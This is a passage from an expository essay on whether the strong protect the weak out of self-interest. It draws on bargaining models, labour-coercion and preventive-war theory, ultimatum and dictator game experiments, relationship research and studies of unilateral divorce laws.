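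The threat of punishment also loses its force if a cheat can move on. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies players who can leave at any time for a new partner who knows nothing about their past. In one of its games, full cooperation is worth 8 a round to each player, but a cheat gets 17 and could do so with a new partner every round. Partners can prevent this by starting slowly, with one round worth 1 to each and another worth 2 before they cooperate fully. Someone who cheats in the third round and then starts again, repeatedly, averages about 6.7 a round, which is less than the 8 a round from staying.

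A slow start is harder on a party with no savings, and one side may lose more from it than the other. In another of these games, the way to build trust with the smallest loss gives one partner 50 in the opening round and the other 5.

### Dividing 100

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict which division two parties will agree on. He suggested the one that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose that they have 100 to divide, that the weaker party's outside option is 0 and that the stronger party's is d. If the stronger party gets x, the product is

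(x − d)(100 − x)

This is largest where its slope, 100 + d − 2x, is zero, so the stronger party gets (100 + d)/2 and the weaker party gets (100 − d)/2. If the stronger party, too, would get nothing elsewhere, the weaker one gets 50. If the stronger party could get 80 elsewhere, the weaker one gets 10, and if it could get the full 100 elsewhere, the weaker one gets nothing.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue against the conventional view that an outside option affects the deal only if a party would really leave to take it. Suppose two parties are dividing 100. Someone who would otherwise get 50 cannot credibly threaten to leave for 40. If the stronger party can get 80 elsewhere, it can refuse anything less than 80, but it has no further claim on the remaining 20. Their experiment supported this prediction over the conventional one.

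| Stronger party's outside option | Weaker party's share by Nash's formula | Weaker party's share if only credible threats count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the weaker party needs 20 a year to live. Neither rule adjusts for this need. If the stronger party can get 80 elsewhere, the first rule gives the weaker party half of what it needs and the second gives it just enough.

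Enlightened self-interest can sometimes lead the stronger party to give the weaker one more than its bargaining share. If they have 100 a year to divide and the stronger party could get 70 elsewhere, Nash's formula gives it 85 and leaves the weaker party 15. If the weaker party needs 20 to survive, it dies, and the stronger one gets 85 this year and 70 in every later year. By paying 20, the stronger party could get 80 every year, which is better if its discount factor is at least a third. But it has no selfish reason to pay more than 20, and once it can get more than 80 elsewhere, it has no selfish reason to keep the weaker party alive.

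### Force as an alternative to care

The stronger party can also get better terms by making the weaker party's alternatives worse. If the lord posts guards on the road to the hills, villagers who flee can expect only 1 a year instead of 5, so a share of 2 is enough to keep them.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who decides how much to spend on force. The model calls this "guns", but it can also mean guards, confiscated identity papers or a court that favors the employer. The employer sets a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses these terms suffers the force before escaping to whatever other living is available. More force makes refusal worse, so the employer can pay less for the same work.

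In this model, force is most useful against people who work hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending 6 on force lets an employer cut the wage for successful work by 10. If the worker succeeds half the time, the employer saves an average of 5, which is less than the force costs. If the worker succeeds 80% of the time, the employer saves an average of 8 and comes out 2 ahead. A higher price for the product makes effort more valuable, so it also leads to more force. For the same reason, a worker is worse off with a more productive employer.

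Better alternatives protect workers by making escape more attractive and by reducing the force that employers choose to use. Driving workers hard costs more when they have somewhere good to go, such as a nearby city. Instead of buying more guns, the employer settles for less effort and so has less use for force.

A labour shortage can lead employers to treat workers better or worse. It raises the price of what each worker produces, which encourages employers to use force, but it also raises what workers can earn elsewhere, which discourages it. The outcome depends on whether the value of workers' output or their earnings elsewhere rise more. If a worker's output is worth 100 and the worker could earn 40 elsewhere, the gap is 60. If a shortage raises these figures to 130 and 50, the gap widens to 80 and employers use more force. If it raises them to 110 and 70, the gap narrows to 40 and they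 use less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this could explain why labour shortages weakened serfdom in western Europe after the Black Death but later accompanied its growth in the east.

This is a problem for the first premise of the argument for care, that the stronger party depends on the weaker. Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to secure the weaker party's work, and force may be the way to do it that takes the fewest resources. The argument then depends mostly on the third premise, that coercion leaves the stronger party worse off than care does. In the model, coercion always harms the workers more than it benefits the employer, but the employer doesn't bear the workers' loss and so has no reason to avoid it.

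Some kinds of work protect workers from coercion better than others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coerced workers have reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to their present employer, because the employer will use more force on them if they become more productive there. They may even gain by sabotaging the employer's equipment. An employer who needs such skills therefore loses more by coercing workers, which may be why slavery has been less common in work that requires care than in work that requires mainly effort. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea had earlier explained the same pattern by arguing that it is hard to frighten people into being careful.

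The model assumes that a small amount of force costs almost nothing, so every employer uses some, and the model cannot show when an employer would use none. It also assumes that employers do not compete for workers. Both assumptions fit a plantation much better than Belden's factory, where an applicant could go to another firm and the law would make force very expensive.

### When the weaker party is growing stronger

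Repeated dealings protect someone only if he survives the first betrayal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They need a sheriff to keep the peace, because neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, however much they care about the future, when the victim would be dead.

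A stronger party may also attack a weaker one that doesn't want to fight, if the weaker one is growing. Suppose two countries divide an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The stronger country would have an 80% chance of winning this year, but only a 30% chance from next year onwards. If it fights now, it can expect an average of 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year.

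If the declining country waits, it can get at most 100 this year. From next year the rising country could expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year from war, so it will accept no less than that in peace, leaving the declining country at most 44. With a discount factor of 0.9, 100 now and 44 a year afterwards is equivalent to a steady 49.6 a year, which is less than the declining country can expect from attacking.

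Both countries would gain from a different deal, in which the rising country takes only 30 a year forever. It would then have more than the 16 a year it can expect from a war now, and the stronger country would have 70 instead of 64. But by next year the rising country could get 56 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 30. The stronger country knows this and does not believe a promise to take only 30, even if it is sincere. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

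The countries in this example know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, even if it does not fear a later attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, although such a sweeping claim is open to dispute for particular wars.

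Patience gave the lord a reason to spare the village, but it gives the stronger country a reason to attack. With these numbers, the country attacks only if its discount factor is above about 0.64, because a less patient one would enjoy this year's 100 and worry less about the decline.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here peace saves 20 a year. If the stronger country's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 60%, the rising country would need 32 a year. The stronger country would keep 68, which is more than it could expect from war, so it would have no reason to attack. For patient countries, war becomes attractive to the stronger side once its chance of winning drops by more than 25 percentage points.

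Fearon argues that a rising country can sometimes make itself safer by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. If it could reliably keep the other country's chance of winning a war at 55% or more, that country would have no reason to attack. This is easier when the strength comes from territory, which one country can hand to another, than when it comes from knowledge.

Care can create the same problem, because people who are healthier, richer and better educated are often more powerful too. A ruler may refuse to pay for schools that would benefit him for years if he expects the pupils to overthrow him. Powell discusses concessions that make the recipient stronger and lead to further demands. In a model of Fearon's, a long series of such concessions need not cause a war if each shifts power only slightly, because the declining side never quite has reason to fight. But if a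 concession would shift power suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass can, the declining side may fight at once instead. Gradual help may therefore be safer for the recipient than the same help all at once.

### Cooperating without looking

Even if power stays the same, how much a party gives up by keeping its word can vary. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper seems more dependable than one who first asks how many pages it has. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with the envelope game.

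In each round, one player receives a sealed envelope that shows how much he could gain by cheating. The temptation is usually low but occasionally high. He decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or cheat. His partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue or leave. If she continues, there is some chance that they play another round.

Suppose cooperating is worth 10 a round to each of them, and there is a 90% chance of another round as long as she stays. Cooperating is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to him in total. The low temptation is 20 and comes up 90% of the time, while the high temptation is 500. She loses 200 whenever he cheats.

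If she will leave as soon as he looks, then once he has looked he may as well cheat, no matter what the envelope contains. That gives him an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 68. He gets 100 by cooperating without looking, so he leaves the envelope shut. If she tolerated looking and left only when he cheated, he would open every envelope and cheat when the temptation was high, which would give him about 311.

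In the model, a wife who stayed with a man who cheats whenever it is worth his while would gain 10 in nine rounds out of ten and lose 200 in the other, an average loss of 11 a round. She does better to leave a man who looks at what he would gain by cheating, even if he has just cooperated, because looking shows that he will cheat her when the gain is large enough. This gives her a practical reason to object to a husband who stops to consider whether to cooperate.

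In general, let a be his gain from cooperating in one round, w the chance of another round and p the chance that the temptation is low. If the two temptations are L and H, refusing to look makes a difference when

pL + (1 − p)H ≤ a/(1 − w) < H

His average temptation must be no larger than the value of the relationship, but his highest temptation must exceed it. Cheating must also do the partner so much harm that she would rather be alone than with someone who cooperates only when it is cheap. The middle row of this table is the case above:

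| High temptation | Average temptation | Value of the relationship | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 26 | 100 | Can cooperate even if he looks |
| 500 | 68 | 100 | Can cooperate only if he doesn't look |
| 1,000 | 118 | 100 | Cheats |

In the first case, she has no reason to mind if he looks, because even the high temptation is worth less to him than the relationship. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would lose far more by ending a valuable partnership. In the last case, choosing not to look no longer helps, because the occasional temptation is so large that he does better by cheating from the start.

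Players need not work out these strategies for themselves. In simulations where players copied the most successful strategies, some populations came to cooperate without looking and to avoid those who looked. In others, players always cheated and their partners always left, an outcome that is stable whatever the payoffs. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) finds that not looking has a similar advantage when people meet only once. It signals that a large temptation will not sway someone, which makes him a more attractive partner.

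The signal works only if a person cannot look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people often reveal that they are looking by hesitating or asking questions. That is plausible for a husband and wife, but a company's directors can privately study the cost of keeping a promise and then announce their decision without hesitation.

The weaker party must also be able to leave, and the stronger party must lose something if she does. A wife who depends on her husband for food and shelter may see that he is calculating whether to cooperate and still have to stay, so he can keep calculating without losing her. Even a husband who has never calculated this way may stop cooperating if his circumstances change permanently. Hoffman and colleagues expect love to survive a single tempting offer, but they think that someone who becomes unexpectedly successful, and will have such offers for years,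 may fall out of love.

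## Laboratory experiments with unequal players

Much of the evidence on whether people behave as these models predict comes from the two games that Vanderschraaf combined. In both, one player (the proposer) decides how to divide some money with another (the responder). In the dictator game the responder has to accept the division, while in the ultimatum game the responder can refuse it and leave both with nothing.

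If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept a few cents rather than nothing, so the proposer would offer only that. Real responders often refuse small offers, even though this costs them money. Proposers therefore have a selfish reason to offer more, but only because responders care about more than money.

Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Christoph Engel (2011) combined 616 dictator game treatments from 131 papers. According to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, dictators in Engel's data gave away 28.35% on average. Engel also reconstructed 20,813 individual decisions, and the dictator gave something in about 64% of them.

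The two averages differ by about 12 percentage points. On the simplest reading, an average proposer who offers 40% would have given 28% anyway and adds 12 points to avoid a refusal, so a little under a third of the offer is strategic. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), uses the same comparison to separate fairness from fear of rejection, and notes that very few cross-country studies have included both games. The estimate is rough because the two averages mostly come from different people in different laboratories.

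The 28% figure may also overstate the dictators' generosity. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce Engel's work, lists a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) that found his results robust with one important exception. In some versions of the game the dictator can take money from the other player as well as give it, as powerful people outside the laboratory often can, and dictators with this option give noticeably less. Someone who gives 2 euros when the choice runs from 0 to 10 may only be avoiding the least generous option.

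### Little power and no power

The two games are the ends of a scale. van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016), in *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, describe a version that covers the points in between, in which a refusal shrinks both players' shares by some fraction. Suppose the proposer keeps 70 out of 100 and offers 30:

| Fraction of the money that survives a refusal | Proposer gets after a refusal | Responder gets after a refusal | What the refusal costs the proposer |
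| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ultimatum game) | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 27 | 7 |
| 1 (dictator game) | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The last column measures how much the proposer depends on the responder, which in Emerson's terms is the responder's power over the proposer. If this dependence is what protects the weak, offers should fall steadily from the top row to the bottom.

Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, tested this with a modified ultimatum game. Offers fell as power shifted towards the person dividing the money, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all, so people with no power did better than people with a little. The experimenters' explanation was that dividers see a recipient with a little power as an opponent and work out how little he will accept, but feel responsible for a recipient who has none. In their analysis,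 this feeling of responsibility accounted for the rise in offers.

An earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt supports the same conclusion. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* reports that people in the dictator game felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly than people in the ultimatum game did. It is still hard to be sure that this feeling causes the generosity, because someone who has already decided to give may well report feeling responsible.

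This finding is the best laboratory support for Hume's view that humanity would lead us to treat his feeble creatures gently. It also weakens the claim that the weak are protected because the strong depend on them. That claim holds over most of the range of power, where the strong offer less when they have less to lose. At the bottom of the range, something other than dependence protects the weak, and it seems to require that the strong have nothing to bargain about. A little power might therefore be worse than none, because the strong would treat the weaker party as an adversary even though it has too little leverage to win anything.

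The recipients in the experiment did not expect this. They wanted more power, and especially wanted to avoid having none. Wanting power was a mistake in a single game with a conscientious stranger, but it looks sensible as a general policy to disinterested observers and players alike, because a veto influences anyone who dislikes losing money, including people who feel no responsibility for the recipient.

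The rise at the bottom of the scale does not always appear. In the experiment that Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, ran with 256 Finnish students, one proposer divided 100 points among himself and three responders, round after round, and had to give each responder at least 10. The responders could pay into a common pot, and the more they paid, the likelier the proposer was to lose his whole share for that round. They kept whatever he had given them and they had not spent. The experimenters varied how much resistance cost:

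| Resistance | Proposer claims | Each responder receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 48.8 | 17.1 |
| Hard | 47.6 | 17.5 |
| Medium | 37.4 | 20.9 |
| Easy | 34.2 | 21.9 |

Responders who could not resist at all received about as much as those who could barely resist, and less than those with a usable threat. The test is imperfect because the minimum of 10 points may have satisfied proposers' consciences, and only 16 groups played in each of the top two rows. Still, if powerlessness reliably made proposers feel responsible, responders in the first row should have received more than those in the second.

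The proposers changed their offers as soon as they learned that the responders could resist, without waiting for a rejection. The obstacle here was therefore not a lack of foresight, which is the fifth premise of the argument for care. The responders also adapted, and in the hard condition they came to accept unequal offers as the game went on.

Power could lower offers by making people less generous, or by changing what they think the other player will accept. Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, tried to distinguish these effects in 98 online games between Swiss students, who divided up 300 tedious sums instead of money. If the responder refused an offer, the total work doubled, and who did most of it depended on the version of the game. In the version with a weak responder, a proposer might offer to do 30 sums and leave 270 to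 the other player. If the responder refused, he had to do 330 and the proposer 270. Proposers made such greedy offers more often when the responder was weak. But the amount players donated to the Red Cross did not vary with their power, which suggests that power had changed their bargaining but not their generosity. With only 30 to 38 games in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on donations.

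Threats also seem to matter less when the weaker party has shown trust. In the trust game, one player can keep a sum of money or hand it to a second player, in which case it triples and the second player decides how to divide it. Van Dijk and colleagues let the first player reject the division. In their first experiment, with 84 students at Leiden, players were much more willing to hand over the money when they could punish a bad division. In a second experiment, the threat had little effect on the players dividing the money, who mostly behaved well without it. As in the 2008 experiment, the vulnerable players put more weight on their power to retaliate than the other players' behaviour justified.

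### When the rich player needs the poor one

In all of these games, the players divide something they already have. The argument for care is usually about people who produce something together, and the most informative experiment on that is in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited 436 people online and paired them, and 203 pairs finished. In every round each player received an endowment of points and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and split the fund equally. Every multiplier was below 2, so a player got back less than a point for each point contributed, and did best in any single round by contributing nothing. The game lasted at least 20 rounds, and from then on each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another.

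There were five versions. For versions in which one player is richer, the table lists that player first. The discount factors follow from the paper's condition for full cooperation to last, which has the same form as the lord's restraint condition.

| Version | Endowments | Multipliers | Each player's payoff if both give everything | Lowest discount factor for full cooperation | Rounds in which both gave everything |
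| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 72.5 | None | 16% |

Pairs in which one player had three times the other's endowment cooperated as well as equal pairs did, provided the richer player was also the more productive. Pairs cooperated less when only their endowments differed, and least when the richer player was the less productive.

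The fifth column explains most of this. A rich player who ignores his partner keeps 75 points a round. Full cooperation brings him 87.5 if he is the more productive player, 80 if the two are equally productive, and 72.5 if he is the less productive. In the last case he earns 2.5 points more on his own, and no amount of patience changes that. The argument's first premise, that the stronger party depends on the weaker, is then false.

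Some pairs in this last version found another arrangement. In 12.4% of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 of his points and the richer one also gave 25, a third of what he had. This left the richer player with 90 points and the poorer one with 40, so each gained 15 compared with no cooperation. Their total was 130, instead of the 145 they could have had under full cooperation. Equal gains gave the richer player a reason to cooperate, but they left the poorer player with far less than the 72.5 he would have had under full cooperation.

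The game's rules split the fund equally, which obliges a rich player to subsidise a poor one whenever both contribute fully. A lord who could set the shares would keep more, and cooperation with a poor but productive village could then survive on worse terms for the village. Hauser and colleagues also found in their theoretical work that when one player holds nearly all the endowment, cooperation fails however productive each player is, because the poor player has too little to withhold.

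Unequal players may also fail to cooperate because they have different expectations. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes later experiments by Wang, Couto and Hilbe. Mismatched expectations delayed agreement in these experiments, although people still clearly preferred fairness.

### Helping without asking the price

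The envelope game predicts that people will prefer partners who cooperate without checking what it costs them. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jillian Jordan and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two experiments. In the first, a player decided whether to pay to help someone and could find out the exact cost before deciding. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to that player in a trust game. The second experiment measured how long the player considered the cost.

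Helpers were more likely to decide without calculating when observers would learn how they had decided as well as what they had decided. Observers entrusted more to helpers who had not calculated than to those who had. This trust was justified, because the uncalculating helpers also returned more.

The last result matters most to a weaker party, because a signal that anyone could fake would be useless. But the first result shows that some people do make a show of not calculating when others are watching. An employer or a husband who knows he is being watched has a selfish reason to do the same. The experiments gave participants only one later chance to betray anyone, and did not test how people behave after ten years or when the temptation is far larger than the sums in the game. Decision time is also an ambiguous measure, because a quick yes may come from enthusiasm as easily as from a refusal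 to calculate.

### Being told that one is useful

Stocker's hospital patient minded Smith's reasons for visiting. In *The business case for diversity backfires*, Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan (2023) studied how people choosing where to work respond to an employer's reasons for valuing diversity. Many organisations explain why they want to hire from under-represented groups. The "business case" is that diversity improves performance, and the "fairness case" is that it is the right thing to do. In their first study, Georgeac and Rattan classified the statements of 410 large American companies and found the business case far more common.

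Five experiments then randomly assigned people to read different statements from a prospective employer. The participants were 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, two groups of job seekers in science and technology (371 and 509), 480 African American students, and a final group of 1,019 that included white students. Participants from under-represented groups expected to feel less at home in the organisation if they read the business case rather than the fairness case, and were therefore less attracted to it. Georgeac and Rattan put the average drop in expected belonging at 11%, and found that readers of the business case were 16% more worried about being stereotyped.

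Giving no reason worked better still. Readers of the business case were 27% more worried about stereotyping and belonging than people who read a neutral statement. The fairness case did about half as much harm as the business case. Perhaps people take any justification as a sign that the matter was in doubt, and also infer from a justification by results that they will be judged on whether they deliver those results.

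The later experiments repeated the main finding with different groups, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, though the same two researchers ran them all. White students reacted badly to the business case, as minorities did, but men in science and technology were indifferent to the wording. The participants were imagining a job from a few lines of text, whereas someone who has worked at an organisation for a year knows how it treats people and has less need to guess from its website.

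The finding is a practical problem for the argument from self-interest. An organisation that includes people because it needs them does worse at attracting them if it says so. It could keep quiet about its motives, but the people it recruits may eventually find them out, and Aristotle thought they would have more reason to complain if it had pretended to have better ones.

### Small sums and strangers

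The players in these experiments stood to gain very little money. Hauser's players earned an average bonus of $1.70, Gordon and Puurtinen's took home about €14, and the Leiden students received €3.50. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer a smaller share and responders reject fewer offers as the amount at stake rises. Someone annoyed by an offer of a tenth of €10 loses only €1 by refusing it, but few people would refuse a tenth of a year's income. When the stakes are high, other people's pride probably protects the weak less, and the strong have more to gain by testing whether an unfair offer will be refused.

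Most of the players were also anonymous and had no past together. This helps isolate the effect of power, but it removes the guilt, affection and gossip that restrain people who know each other, as well as the resentments that make them treat each other worse. The experimenters usually assigned the powerful role at random. A factory owner who believes he earned his position may feel less responsible for his workers than a student who knows a computer picked him, so the generosity towards the powerless in the 2008 experiment might not carry over to such an owner.

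The main gap in these experiments is that neglect does not make the weak less able to contribute. Belden paid for treatment because untreated addiction was shrinking the supply of people who could run its machines. In these games, the strong can lose money because the weak refuse, resist or stop contributing, but the weak never become ill, leave town or die. In Hauser's experiment, a player whose partner had given nothing for ten rounds still received the same endowment in the eleventh.

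## Studies of couples and of parents and children

Laboratory games leave out the damage that neglect can do over the course of a marriage. A husband who ignores his wife's illness may find a year later that she can no longer work, or that she has left him. The American sociologist Willard Waller, who studied how couples dated in the 1930s, argued that the partner who cares less about a relationship has more power in it, which he called the principle of least interest. According to Right Attitudes' *When One Person is More Interested in a Relationship* (2020), he applied it to families and business deals as well as romances. People also often pretend to be indifferent to improve their standing, which would be pointless if needing the other person did not put them at a disadvantage.

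Oriña, Collins and colleagues, in *Developmental and Dyadic Perspectives on Commitment in Adult Romantic Relationships*, define the less interested partner as the one with less to lose if the relationship ends. On that definition, the principle is Emerson's theory of power applied to couples.

Susan Sprecher and colleagues tested this principle on dating couples in *The principle of least interest* (2006). They asked both partners which of them was more emotionally involved, and followed the couples over time. Equally involved couples were more satisfied and more likely to stay together. Among couples who separated during the study, the balance of involvement was also related to several aspects of the breakup.

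If unequal involvement makes couples less stable, the less involved partner has more power, but in a relationship that may not last. The reverse is also possible, since one partner may lose interest because the relationship is already going badly. Emotional involvement is also only one part of dependence. A wife with no income may love her husband less than he loves her and still have more to lose if they part.

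### Keeping score

In *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships*, Clark and Mills (1979) distinguished two norms of giving. People following an exchange norm give in return for what they have received, while those following a communal norm give because the other person needs something. A partner with little to offer, such as someone who is ill for a year, has a strong claim under the communal norm but a weak one under the exchange norm.

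Faculti's *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (2023) summarises research on how people feel about someone who repays a favour. People who wanted an exchange relationship liked the other person more for repaying them, while those who wanted a communal relationship liked the person less. A colleague who pays you for a lift to the airport is being considerate, but a close friend who insists on paying may seem to be keeping you at a distance.

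Giving according to need can still be self-interested. Clark and Mills accepted, in reply to critics, that people may follow the communal norm partly for approval, or because they expect their partner to meet their own needs later. If both partners reason this way, their arrangement resembles the workmates' collection for the sick, with two members. We therefore can't infer people's motives from the communal norm, which covers only what they think they should do for each other.

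Psychologists call the tendency to expect direct repayment for a favour "exchange orientation". *Pay Me Back* (2025), by Park, Impett and colleagues, studied how it changes over a relationship, using interviews with 7,293 mixed-gender couples from a 13-year German survey, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Can't tally love*. When people kept score more than they usually did, they tended to be less satisfied with their relationship both at the time and two years later, according to PsyPost. Couples did not necessarily benefit when both partners kept score.

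Comparing people with themselves over time is better than comparing scorekeepers with everyone else, because it rules out stable traits, such as a suspicious temperament, as explanations for the result. It does not rule out things that change during the relationship. If a husband starts drinking, his wife may begin to count what she does for him, and she may be unhappier two years later because he is still drinking.

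In a smaller study, *Exploring how exchange orientation affects conflict and intimacy in the daily life*, 82 couples who lived together kept diaries for 28 days. People who tended to keep score felt less close to their partner on days when they had quarrelled than on other days. The difference was smaller for people who kept score less, and general bad mood did not account for it.

Neither study is evidence against enlightened self-interest, which concerns longer-term benefits than the return of a favour. If keeping score does make people unhappy, a selfish person who wants a good marriage has a reason to stop doing it. But the studies do suggest that a couple would be unwise to apply the argument to each other day by day.

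### Staying because the other person needs it

The more powerful partner in a couple, who has less to lose by leaving, may still stay because the other needs the relationship. In *How interdependent are stay/leave decisions?* (2018), Samantha Joel and colleagues looked beyond people's self-interested reasons for staying and asked whether the partner's needs also mattered. The more people thought their partner depended on the relationship, the less likely they were to end it, according to HealthyWomen's *When Love Goes Wrong, Why Some Stay* (2018).

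Joel's participants seemed to respond to how much their partner depended on them. The argument from self-interest doesn't directly predict this, since by that argument people should consider how much they themselves depend on their partner. The finding is closer to Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable.

People might still stay for selfish reasons, since a partner who badly needs the relationship has little bargaining power, which could make staying to their advantage. But Emily Impett, one of the researchers, says in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Why do we stay in unhappy relationships?* that people stay for their partner's sake even when they feel unappreciated. Gratitude therefore does not seem to be what they gain, though they may benefit in some other way.

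They could also be trying to avoid guilt or the disapproval of friends. Guilt is hard to explain by pure self-interest, because people mostly feel guilty about leaving someone in need when they already care about that person or think they owe them something. Disapproval fits self-interest better, since it can hurt someone who cares only about his reputation.

The study also relied on what people believed about their partners. Someone who is afraid to leave may find it comforting to think that the other person couldn't cope alone. The research followed thousands of people over time, so it could relate their beliefs to what they later did, but it did not randomly assign how much their partners needed them. Staying also may not help the partner much. A man who stays out of pity can be bad company for years, and his wife might otherwise have found someone who wanted to be with her.

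### When a spouse could leave without permission

Researchers can't assign people to dependent marriages, but American state legislatures changed how easily a spouse could leave one. Until the 1970s, a husband or wife in most states could veto a divorce. Someone who wanted to escape a violent marriage had to prove the violence in court or persuade the violent partner to agree. Those who left without a divorce could not remarry or take a share of the couple's property. Most states then introduced unilateral divorce, which needs only one spouse's consent.

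In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2006) compared 36 states and the District of Columbia, which made this change at different times, with 14 states whose law did not change. Reforming states already had higher divorce rates, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Stevenson and Wolfers instead compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Between 1976 and 1985, the share of couples reporting violence by the husband fell by 1.7 percentage points in reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. Their estimate of the law's effect is the difference, 4.3 points after rounding, or about a third of the average rate of 11.7%.

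This method removes constant differences between states and national trends that affect them all equally. But it assumes that violence would have followed the same path in both groups without the reform. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (*Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, 2025) explain that researchers usually check this by looking for differences that appear before a law changes.

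The female suicide rate showed no sign of a difference before the reforms, and afterwards it fell by an average of 8% to 10% over 20 years. With about 54 suicides a year per million women, an 8% fall means roughly four fewer per million each year. The fall was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, as one would expect if marriage played a part. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on men's suicides. They also estimated that about 10% fewer women were killed by their partners, but warned that this decline may have started before the law changed.

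The evidence on violence has a more basic weakness. Thirty-one states had already changed their laws by the 1976 survey, so most had no measurement from before the reform. The surveys also covered only couples who were still together, so violence could have fallen because violent couples had split up, without anyone behaving better.

However, divorce seems too rare to explain the whole drop in violence. Stevenson and Wolfers estimated that the married population fell by 1% to 2% over ten years. If 2 couples in every 100 split up because of the law and all of them were violent, violence among the remaining couples would fall from 11.7% to 9.9%, less than half the estimated drop. Abadie and colleagues found that the laws raised divorce rates by about 0.3 per thousand people a year at first, but that this effect turned negative after nine years, while the effect on suicide kept growing.

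Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that the threat of leaving had changed how some spouses treated each other. Being better able to leave helped the worse-treated partner even if that partner stayed. The husband may have needed his wife just as much before the reform, but he could treat her badly without losing her.

The law also helped stronger spouses, because a spouse who wanted to leave no longer needed the other's consent. A wife who had given up work to raise children could no longer demand a good settlement in return for agreeing to a divorce.

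### What later studies found

In *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022) reanalyzed the same data. They reproduced the original figures, but objected that some of the comparisons used states that had already reformed as a control group for states that reformed later. If one state changed its law in 1970 and another in 1980, and each law reduced suicides by a little more every year, suicides would fall equally fast in both states during the 1980s. A comparison between them would then suggest that the second state's law had no effect.

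In this example the mistake hides a benefit, so correcting it need not make the estimated effect smaller. Here is how the results changed:

| Outcome | Original estimate | Estimate with newer methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female suicide, no adjustment for other differences | 9.7% fall | 15.2% fall |
| Female suicide, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% fall | 7.2% fall, not statistically significant |
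| Women killed by their partners | About 10% fall | No significant effect |
| Violence by husbands | 4.3-point fall | Not re-estimated |

Assamidanov and colleagues take this as evidence that the laws did not benefit women overall, which goes too far, at least for suicide. The adjusted estimate is close to the original but much less certain, and it is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. Their stronger point is that, with the newer methods, the fall in suicide became clear only about 15 years after the reform, and much else in women's lives had changed by then. Stevenson and Wolfers had also reported that their estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect once they allowed each state its own trend.

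In Mexico, by contrast, Calabresi (2024) found in *Don't Leave Me Alone* that physical violence against women rose after states introduced unilateral divorce, mostly among women who stayed married. The study drew on differences in when states made the change, using a method designed for reforms whose effects vary. Calabresi also found signs that some men were reacting against their wives' new freedom and that others were using violence to get what they wanted.

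In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coerced labour, employers use less force when workers have better alternatives. A husband may instead become more violent when his wife's alternatives improve, if he thinks violence will frighten her out of leaving. Giving the weaker party an exit gives the stronger one more reason to treat them well, but it may also give more reason to intimidate them, particularly where the police and courts do little to stop intimidation.

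### When parents no longer needed a child

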